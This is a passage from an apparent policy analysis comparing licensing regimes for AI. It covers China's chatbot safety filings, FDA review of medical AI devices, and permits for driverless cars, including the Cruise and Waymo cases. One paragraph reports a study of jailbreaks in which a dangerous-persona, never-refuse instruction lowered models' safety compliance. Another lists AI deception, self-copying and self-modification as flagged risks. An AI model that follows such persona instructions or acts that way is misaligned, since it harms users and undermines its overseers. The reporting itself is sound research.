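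The same flexibility can help applicants. Under the 2024 document, a company that missed a requirement could explain why and either prove that another measure was just as effective or submit a plan for meeting the requirement later. The company would then conclude in its report that it "partially" met the requirements. The document did not specify whether that was enough for approval, which left the decision to officials.

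Officials can contribute most where the standard sets no numerical threshold. For example, a provider whose service offers medical information or psychological counselling must have protections "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario". An official who examines the service can ask who responds when a user is in danger, which counting acceptable answers would not show.

Pi and colleagues question whether the authorities can verify such detailed submissions. The Cyberspace Administration completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, or about two a day. Registering apps that call a filed model saves officials from reviewing the same model hundreds of times, but a counselling app can then get the same light check as a homework helper. After launch, providers have ten working days to report changes to their filed information, and under the standard, they reassess the model themselves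 after an important update.

China has also begun to treat companion services separately. Interim measures on human-like AI took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. One companion service was among the autumn's filings. The bulletin also reports that the first stage of a national enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the two official lists at the end of October. Most of the non-compliant products were therefore probably on neither list, and a review before launch cannot stop companies that never apply for one.

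### Safety and censorship in one score

Several of the 31 risks would be uncontroversial almost anywhere, such as incitement to terrorism, breaches of privacy and gender discrimination. Rules against others protect the Communist Party's hold on power. The eight risks under "socialist core values" include subverting state power, "overthrowing the socialist system" and harming the national image. One of the eight is any other content that the law prohibits, so the authorities can extend the list without amending the standard.

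The quotas give these political risks extra weight. Each of the eight needs at least 50 test questions and 200 blocked keywords, while danger to a person's health needs 20 questions and no keywords. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Party finds objectionable. Because a single score covers everything, an official who sees a score of 93 per cent cannot tell whether the other 7 per cent was criticism of the government or encouragement of violence.

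The questions used to test whether a chatbot refuses too often must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot protect itself by having its chatbot refuse all questions on these subjects, and has a strong reason to train it to give answers that officials will accept. Users in China may find this influence harder to notice than a refusal.

The most catastrophic risks receive less attention. The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. These risks overlap with the red lines that Russell and others proposed, but the document set no test for them, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits the passage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025)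 argues that China could extend its numerical thresholds and pre-launch assessments to more severe threats. The administrative machinery exists, but the pass marks would have to be much stricter, since nobody would accept a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten.

Evidence about the regime's effect on safety is limited. CSET questions how closely companies follow the standards while racing to release new models, and Pi and colleagues deliberately did not assess effectiveness. The most direct measurements come from Cui and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai, who put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. On average, the Chinese models complied more than the others in all six categories. Their lead was largest on socialist core values and the Chinese constitution, and smallest on commercial violations.

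Five of the 11 foreign models also met the threshold. Claude 4.5 complied in 98.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China. The Chinese model Yi-34B, which came out before the 2024 document, complied in 73.2 per cent. Newer models may comply more often because they are better trained, so Yi-34B's low score is weak evidence that the rules raised compliance.

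The Chinese models held up better when the researchers tried to break their safeguards. Instructions to adopt a dangerous persona and never refuse reduced average compliance from 97 to 91 per cent for the Chinese models and from 89 to 61 per cent for the foreign ones. This may reflect a gain in safety, since a model that resists such instructions is harder to misuse, but compliance here includes political obedience, and the study did not compare any model before and after filing. The results are consistent with a regime that has changed Chinese models' political answers much more than their safety in other respects.

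## Medical AI: approval of each device for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical AI much more narrowly than China judges chatbots, which can pass their safety test with one score covering every subject users might raise. The maker of a medical product states what it is for, and the FDA decides whether the evidence supports that use. If the agency clears a program for finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the maker may not market it for finding tumours, however good it is at that. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the agency had authorised 1,614 devices containing AI by September 2026, about three quarters of them in radiology.

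### Intended use, risk class and route

American law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers this intended use largely from the maker's claims. An application also describes the patients, user and setting. The agency puts each device in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high), and the class largely determines how the maker applies.

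| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | AI devices by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II, where a similar device is already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device, often without a new clinical trial | 1,553 (96.2 per cent) |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That the device is reasonably safe and effective under stated controls | 40 (2.5 per cent) |
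| Premarket approval | Class III | That this particular device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials | 21 (1.3 per cent) |

A 510(k) application compares a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The applicant may still have to supply performance data, but does not have to prove safety from scratch.

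When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new type of device and writes "special controls" that every later device of that type must meet. Later makers can then apply through 510(k), with the first device as their predicate. Unlike California's legislators, who wrote rules for chatbots that no official had examined, the FDA writes these rules after examining a real product.

### LumineticsCore, from trial to clearance

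The AI device LumineticsCore took the De Novo route, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts it among the landmark clearances. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels that can cause blindness. No specialist needs to look at the photographs, so a family doctor's practice can use it. In 2018 its maker, then selling it as IDx-DR, applied for a single use: detecting more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with it.

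The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues published the trial that year. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Graders at a specialist reading centre judged separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. The software was meant to detect 85 per cent of people with the condition and correctly clear 82.5 per cent of the others. The FDA's analysis covered the 819 participants with complete results.

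| Software's answer | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to an eye specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in a year | 25 | 556 |

The software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of affected participants (173 of 198) and cleared 89.5 per cent of unaffected participants (556 of 621). Both figures were above their targets, but because of the small number of affected participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure extends down to about 82 per cent.

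The software's usefulness depends on who takes the test. Nearly a quarter of the trial's participants had the condition, and 73 per cent of the referrals were correct. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have it, the same software would correctly refer 87 patients in every 1,000 and wrongly refer about 94, so more than half of its referrals would be false alarms. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the patients, which the maker must give when applying for approval for a stated use.

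The maker of IDx-DR filed its application in January 2018 and the FDA granted it on 11 April. The agency advised against using the software on pregnant women and people who had already had laser treatment on the eye, among others. Its special controls for this type of device require clinical performance data, training for the people who take the pictures, and a protocol for deciding which technical changes could affect safety. A rival, EyeArt, gained 510(k) clearance in 2020 with IDx-DR as its predicate, but the controls still required its maker to supply clinical data.

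### Software that changes after approval

A maker normally needs a new authorisation before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety. This works for a hip implant, but the maker of an AI program may want to retrain it every few months. Since 2022, American law has let makers submit a change control plan with the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the maker must still meet labelling and quality control requirements, and that some changes require a new application.

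In 2019 the FDA illustrated the idea with software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the software on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained version passes the agreed tests, the maker can install it. If the maker then discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it starts, it must apply again to offer that use, even if the change would be valuable, because the use is outside the plan and the FDA has not examined it.

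A plan of this kind is a rule for one product, written by its maker and approved by the regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the maker of a hiring tool approves its own plan. The American version works best when the maker controls the changes. A company that builds a therapy app on another firm's language model may not know how the model's next version will behave differently, so it cannot easily describe the change in advance.

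### Trials, recalls and waiting times

LumineticsCore had an unusually good trial. In 2025 Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices in *JAMA Network Open*. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56 per cent of the devices, stated that there had been none for 24 per cent, and were unclear for the rest. Fewer than one in ten of the reported studies were described as prospective, meaning that researchers designed the test before collecting the patients' data. Most AI devices read images, so researchers can test them on stored scans with known diagnoses. Such tests can measure accuracy well, but they cannot show whether a tired radiologist will trust the software too much.

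In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with its recall database (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recall events, and diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. Seventy-nine events (43.4 per cent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. When the study ended, 108 events were still unresolved.

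Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4 per cent of devices are recalled within a year and 8.2 per cent within five. A recall does not mean that a patient was harmed, and it may require only a software correction. But a low recall rate is weak evidence of accuracy. If a program misses 18 cancers in 100 when its maker promised 13, a hospital may never find out, because nobody routinely reads the same scans again.

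Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if 4 per cent of validated devices had a recall, about 10 per cent of the others would. The study adjusted for medical specialty, period of clearance and type of company, but it could not establish that the lack of reported validation caused the recalls. The difference between types of company was even larger. Publicly traded firms made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these firms to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that their products have more users to notice faults, since these firms accounted for nearly 99 per cent of the recalled units.

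The study relied on public summaries, so a trial a company never reported would count as missing. The study also had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers.

The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) applications within 90 days and most De Novo requests within 150. These targets exclude the time applicants take to answer the FDA's questions, so the real wait is often longer, and the trial has to be done before applying. At an FDA meeting in November 2025, the head of Kintsugi, which screens voices for signs of depression, complained that start-ups struggle with long regulatory cycles. LumineticsCore's review was fast, at three months, partly because the FDA gave it priority.

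### Approval by resemblance

Critics of 510(k) object that a maker has to show only that its device is about as good as an earlier one, not that it works. The earlier device may itself have been cleared by comparison with something older, and small losses can add up along such a chain. In a hypothetical case, the first device catches 92 per cent of tumours and the FDA accepts each successor if it is no more than 3 percentage points worse than its predicate. After five generations, a device that catches 77 per cent could still pass. A fixed minimum is safer than a comparison with the latest product because it does not fall with each generation.

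In its defence, the FDA says it does look at the device itself. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reports that, when the agency updated its list in 2024, it described "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", including whether the study participants were diverse enough for the intended use. Comparison is also a reasonable way to save effort. If five companies sell software that measures the heart on the same type of scan, a sixth does not need to prove again that the measurement is useful to doctors. Requiring a new trial each time would also discourage makers from improving old products.

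The quality of a 510(k) review therefore depends heavily on what the FDA required of the first device. EyeArt's maker had to supply clinical data, but where the controls require less, later devices of the same type can reach patients without clinical testing. This suggests that Congress could keep 510(k) and the FDA could tighten the controls for types of device that have caused problems.

Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the recall study, wants makers either to run proper human studies first or to receive "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025). An expiry date seems the better option for most image-reading software. Hospitals could start using the product, which is the only way to get evidence about real use, and the maker would still have to prove that it works. But the FDA would have to withdraw products that hospitals depend on, which regulators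 find much harder than refusing them at the start.

### A hypothetical AI therapist

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, how it should assess generative AI that treats mental illness. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental-health condition.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the committee considered, a chatbot built on a large language model that holds conversations like those with a human therapist. A doctor prescribes it to adults with major depression who are not in therapy, and they use it alone at home. The FDA then asked what would change if the maker wanted to sell it more widely. The committee's answers below come from FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief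 Summary* (2025).

| Proposed use | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with a diagnosis | Could widen access to care; testing should begin with clinicians supervising |
| Without prescription, for people with a diagnosis | Only for mild depression, with evidence as good as for supervised use and a way to verify the diagnosis |
| Without prescription, diagnosing and treating depression itself | Much riskier, because current systems cannot reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent |
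| Without prescription, diagnosing and treating several conditions | The highest risk, needing very strong evidence |
| For patients aged 21 or under | Large trials in young people and continuous oversight by clinicians; strong discomfort with any use without a prescription |

The maker could offer all five with almost the same software. A statute on what a chatbot may write would treat them alike, but the committee wanted very different evidence for each because the patients differ, as does the chance that someone will notice when something goes wrong. This is the best argument in medicine for judging deployments one at a time.

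The committee also heard from Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College about an existing system, Therabot, which his team trained on conversations written by experts. In a randomised trial, it produced strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But the control group was on a waiting list, which the committee considered a weak comparison because people who get any attention tend to do better than people who get none. The researchers also read every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial did not test how Therabot would perform if a company sold it without that supervision.

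A rule requiring human supervision would also have to address staffing. One committee member asked how to stop companies from satisfying a "human in the loop" rule with too few staff, and the head of a counselling app replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. The number needed presumably depends on how ill the users are and how often the software refers cases to staff.

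New York and California both require reminders that the user is talking to a machine, but such reminders met with skepticism. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association noted that people often ignore frequent alerts. Committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may have to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

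Some speakers doubted that the FDA could handle these products at all. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, called 510(k) inappropriate for them and thought an understaffed agency would find it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned that a company could use FDA authorisation as a shield when an injured patient sues. This worry has some legal basis. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally does not block injury claims under state law, but in 2008 it held that full premarket approval, which involves a more thorough review, blocks many of them.

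### What falls outside review

The FDA can review a product only if it counts as a medical device. In January 2026, the agency narrowed what it intends to review when it revised its guidance on wellness products and on decision-support software, which advises doctors. It did not ask for public comment first. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, expect many more products to reach the market without review.

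The case of WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, illustrates the change on wellness. The FDA had warned the company that its blood-pressure feature was a medical device, whatever the marketing claimed, because blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing hypertension. Under the new guidance, a product that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can count as a wellness product if the maker intends it only for wellness, makes no medical claims and meets several other conditions. The wristband may suggest that the user see a health professional, but it may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, and it seems perverse that a maker can avoid review by giving less information to a user with dangerous blood pressure.

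In 2016, Congress set four conditions under which decision-support software is not a device. The software must not analyse medical images or patterns of signals from the body. It must work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional check the basis for its advice. The FDA used to treat a program that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now declines to enforce its requirements for such a program if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), does not define that phrase. The guidance gives examples instead.

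| The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | The FDA still oversees |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting heart trouble in the next 24 hours from the same information |
| Recommending an approved antibiotic from symptoms and recent history | Doing so after also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
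| Proposing a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Producing the findings from the image itself |

The distinctions are sensible, since a doctor has less time to question a warning about tonight than one about the next ten years. But the examples don't make clear whether a prediction for the next month needs review. Even a licensing system needs a rule about who must apply, and this one also leaves many cases unclear.

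The exemption for decision support applies only to software for health professionals. The hypothetical pharmacy chain's assistant would not qualify, because it renews prescriptions itself. A general chatbot is outside FDA review because its maker does not sell it as a medical product. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. The FDA reviews none of those conversations. A companion app like the one in the nineteen-year-old's case would also be outside FDA review as long as its operator never claimed to treat anyone.

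Companies respond to these incentives. At the November meeting, a representative of Slingshot AI described its app Ash, which helps users with stress and relationships, as a low-risk wellness product. Zuckerman answered that users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises medical technology firms, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while firms waited for clearer requirements. A company that openly offers treatment has to prove that it works, but can avoid this requirement by attracting the same users with vaguer promises.

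As of September 2026 the FDA had still not authorised any device that uses generative AI, so the exception for FDA-regulated chatbots in California's Adam's Law had little to apply to. However, the agency's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies sell devices without prior authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

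### Systems with no single use

Approval for a stated use suits LumineticsCore because its task has a right answer. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) points out that testers of such predictive systems know what they are measuring, can limit the inputs and can repeat one another's results. A generative model has no task of this kind, so testers measure general abilities, often with multiple-choice questions, and those abilities are often only weakly connected to performance in a real job.

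Testing every use separately quickly becomes impractical. If people consult a general assistant about 500 conditions and the FDA requires 3,000 error-free trials for each, the maker needs 1.5 million trials, and perhaps as many again after the next major update. By the rule of three, 3,000 error-free trials are enough to put the error rate for a condition below 1 in 1,000. A single pooled test would need far fewer trials, but, like the Chinese score, it could let good answers about colds hide bad ones about chest pain.

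In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem, with 26 questions for the public. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the proposals. The agency would sort devices by how independently they act, from offering information to acting alone, and by how serious a wrong answer would be. It would then assess them somewhat as hospitals and licensing boards assess doctors, with standard tests, then supervised practice and regular re-examination. For example, the software might first run alongside normal care without affecting treatment, so that clinicians could compare its answers with their own.

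The comparison with doctors is attractive because nobody approves a doctor one disease at a time. However, medical exams work because a person who passes them usually has many other abilities that the examiners never test, and it is risky to assume the same of language models. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the November meeting that models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams but failed to recognise impossible questions and answered them with high confidence. Supervised practice would probably reveal more than the exam. Some lawyers also question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

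The FDA's tests would still apply to the finished product and its intended use. Developers of general models could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about them, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this would not authorise the models for any medical use. Each company that built a device on such a model would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. This seems the right division of work, although it does not address patients who ask the general model directly instead of using the device.

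The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Someone also has to do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but in her experience do not always do so. She said that large teaching hospitals examine their AI tools closely, and that a small clinic will probably find this much harder.

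The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports sorting devices by independence and consequences but wants the FDA to refine the scheme (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Covington noted in August that it is unclear how the new categories relate to Classes I to III, so developers cannot yet use the categories to tell which route they would have to take.

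If the FDA authorises a chatbot that treats depression, the first one will probably need a De Novo decision, and the agency's controls for it will matter more than the decision. Later makers could then cite that chatbot as a predicate, the existing device with which a new one is compared. Chatbots are harder to compare than programs that measure the heart, whose results on the same scan can be checked number by number. Two chatbots built on different language models could have the same intended use and similar average results but respond quite differently to a patient who mentions giving away her cat, which can be a warning sign of suicide.

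## Driverless cars: permits for named services in California and authorisation in Britain

Regulators can compare a driverless car with human drivers, whose crashes the police have recorded for decades, but they have no such benchmark for a chatbot that treats depression. Even with a benchmark for driverless cars, governments decide in very different ways which ones may use public roads. The US federal government writes detailed standards for the vehicle and lets makers certify their own products. California gives each company permits for stated operating conditions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a careful and competent human driver as its standard and requires official authorisation for vehicles that drive themselves.

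| System | What the law specifies in advance | What an official judges before use |
|---|---|---|
| US federal standards | Equipment, braking and crash protection, in detail | Nothing, unless the maker needs an exemption |
| California's permits | Test miles, reports and emergency procedures | Whether this company's system poses an "unreasonable risk" in the stated conditions |
| Britain's 2024 Act | A general standard of safety | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and circumstances |

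### Federal standards cover the vehicle but not the driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set prescriptive rules for features including stopping distances, lamps and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. NHTSA tests some cars after they go on sale, and it can order a recall if a car doesn't meet a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

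The federal standards leave driving to the driver, whom a state tests and licenses. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, built much of its fleet by adding sensors and software to an ordinary electric Jaguar. Such a car can meet every federal standard without any federal official having assessed how the software drives. But a small delivery robot with no room for people can violate the standards because it has no mirrors. The standards are therefore both under-inclusive and over-inclusive for driverless vehicles.

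Exemptions deal with the second problem. The maker of an unusual vehicle applies to NHTSA, usually with evidence that the vehicle is as safe as one that complies, and the agency can attach conditions. Nuro obtained an exemption for a delivery robot in 2020. Such an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year from one maker. Waymo's 2026 recall covered more than 3,800 cars, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*, and a fleet of that size without steering wheels would have needed a second year of exemptions. Applicants can also wait years for a decision. General Motors applied in February 2022 for its Origin, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel, and still had no answer when it shelved the vehicle in July 2024. The federal government thus reviews individual driverless vehicles mainly when they lack familiar equipment, which has little to do with how well they drive.

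### California's permits

A company needs permission from two state agencies before it can charge for driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and how the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. Under rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks.

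California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the requirements for a permit application. The company must define the conditions in which its cars will operate and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. It must describe its safety case, which covers AI safety and cybersecurity among other things. It must also certify that the cars are designed to obey the traffic code except when safety requires otherwise. The DMV approves a complete application if testing has satisfied it that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death.

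The California DMV uses a prescriptive rule for the test miles and an open-ended standard for the final decision. It chose not to impose a technical standard. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so each company must state which standards and methods it applied.

A permit holder must apply again if it wants to use a new type of road, enter a new area, change its operating hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For most cars, the holder must submit an updated safety case and complete another 25,000 test miles. New driving software is not on the list of changes that need an amended permit, although an update can change how every car in the fleet behaves overnight. The FDA's change control plans look better on this point, because a maker must explain in advance how it will test each planned update.

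### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, contains very little detail about driving. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if it can drive itself safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

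"Acceptably" is as vague here as "acceptable" is in the EU's AI Act. But the maker of a hiring tool in the EU decides for itself what is acceptable, whereas in Britain the transport secretary decides before authorising a vehicle. The authorisation specifies where and when the vehicle may drive itself, and the transport secretary can later vary, suspend or withdraw it.

British courts already use the standard of a competent and careful driver to define dangerous driving, which is driving that falls far below it. But a court applies the standard to one person's driving on one occasion, while an official has to apply it to millions of future miles. As with the pharmacy's assistant, a driverless car could be safer than people overall and still make a mistake that no careful person would make. The Act's test concerns overall safety, which suggests that such a car could pass.

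The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It is therefore too early to tell how strictly officials will interpret the standard.

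### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the vehicle standards forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Its maker must have an audited safety management system and show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Monitoring continues after sale. The draft relied on a safety case instead of a single bright-line measure of performance, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

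The forum's members regulate cars in different ways, so it adopted identical rules under two international agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that require official approval of vehicles, as the EU and Britain do. The parallel text is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that countries may then incorporate this text into their own law.

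Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to do so within about a month, but in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, François Guichard, the secretary of the working party responsible, gave January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, since UN vehicle regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force. So in early December 2026 it had been adopted but was probably not yet in force. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, the federation's Stefano Ammirati called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework. The rules leave many decisions to national governments, including who may run a taxi service with an approved vehicle.

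### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. The CPUC authorised both companies to run driverless services across the city in August 2023, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Later that month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

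At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, an unidentified driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then began to pull over with the woman still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had therefore moved the car out of traffic.

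Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The video the officials saw ended at the first stop, and according to the DMV, Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October, with immediate effect.

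The DMV gave two reasons in its order. The car's second movement indicated that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed the second reason. A law firm it hired reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show the full video but had internet problems, and had then failed to mention the dragging.

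The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing, but the company could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The suspensions had no fixed end date, and to get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. It recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report with NHTSA about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month.

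The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit without proving in court that the company had broken a traffic law or waiting for someone else to be hurt. But Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers for 22 days after the crash, partly because the officials responsible for the permit had not seen what happened.

### Waymo's freeway ban, November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 while it changed its software, because its cars had driven into sections closed for construction. A recall came after at least 13 such incidents. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that service on ordinary streets continued. Waymo began restoring freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

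The repair did not last. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The public learned of the ban six days later.

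Waymo answered that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

The ban shows that writing operating conditions into a permit lets the DMV restrict part of a service without stopping all of it. Under the April rules, the DMV can remove a type of road, reduce the fleet or the hours, or require a person in the car, and it can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. It removed freeways from both of Waymo's driverless permits, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports, and left the rest of the permits unchanged. Passengers could still take a Waymo across San Francisco on ordinary streets. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo could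 keep testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which should help it collect that proof.

Cruise received a much broader suspension because its car had dragged a pedestrian on an ordinary city street and the DMV no longer trusted what the company told it. Waymo's known failures were concentrated on one type of road. But city streets have construction zones too, so the DMV had to judge whether the same software was safe enough there, at lower speeds. The DMV's earlier confidence had been misplaced. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports the department's finding that the incursions had continued despite corrective actions and restrictions.

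### Waymo's safety record

According to Potter, Waymo claims 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer serious ones. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the 82 per cent figure comes from Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

In a 2025 paper, Waymo's researchers compared crashes per million miles over the company's first 56.7 million miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. They adjusted the human rate for the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the second raises the human rate and so makes Waymo look better. Outsiders can check many of the crashes because NHTSA requires companies to report them, but they mostly have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

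The difference is too large to be due to chance. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and 82 per cent fewer would be about 194. Random variation in a count of that size is around 14 crashes either way. The comparison could be wrong by more than that, but Waymo would still have 64 per cent fewer injury crashes even if the human rate were half as high.

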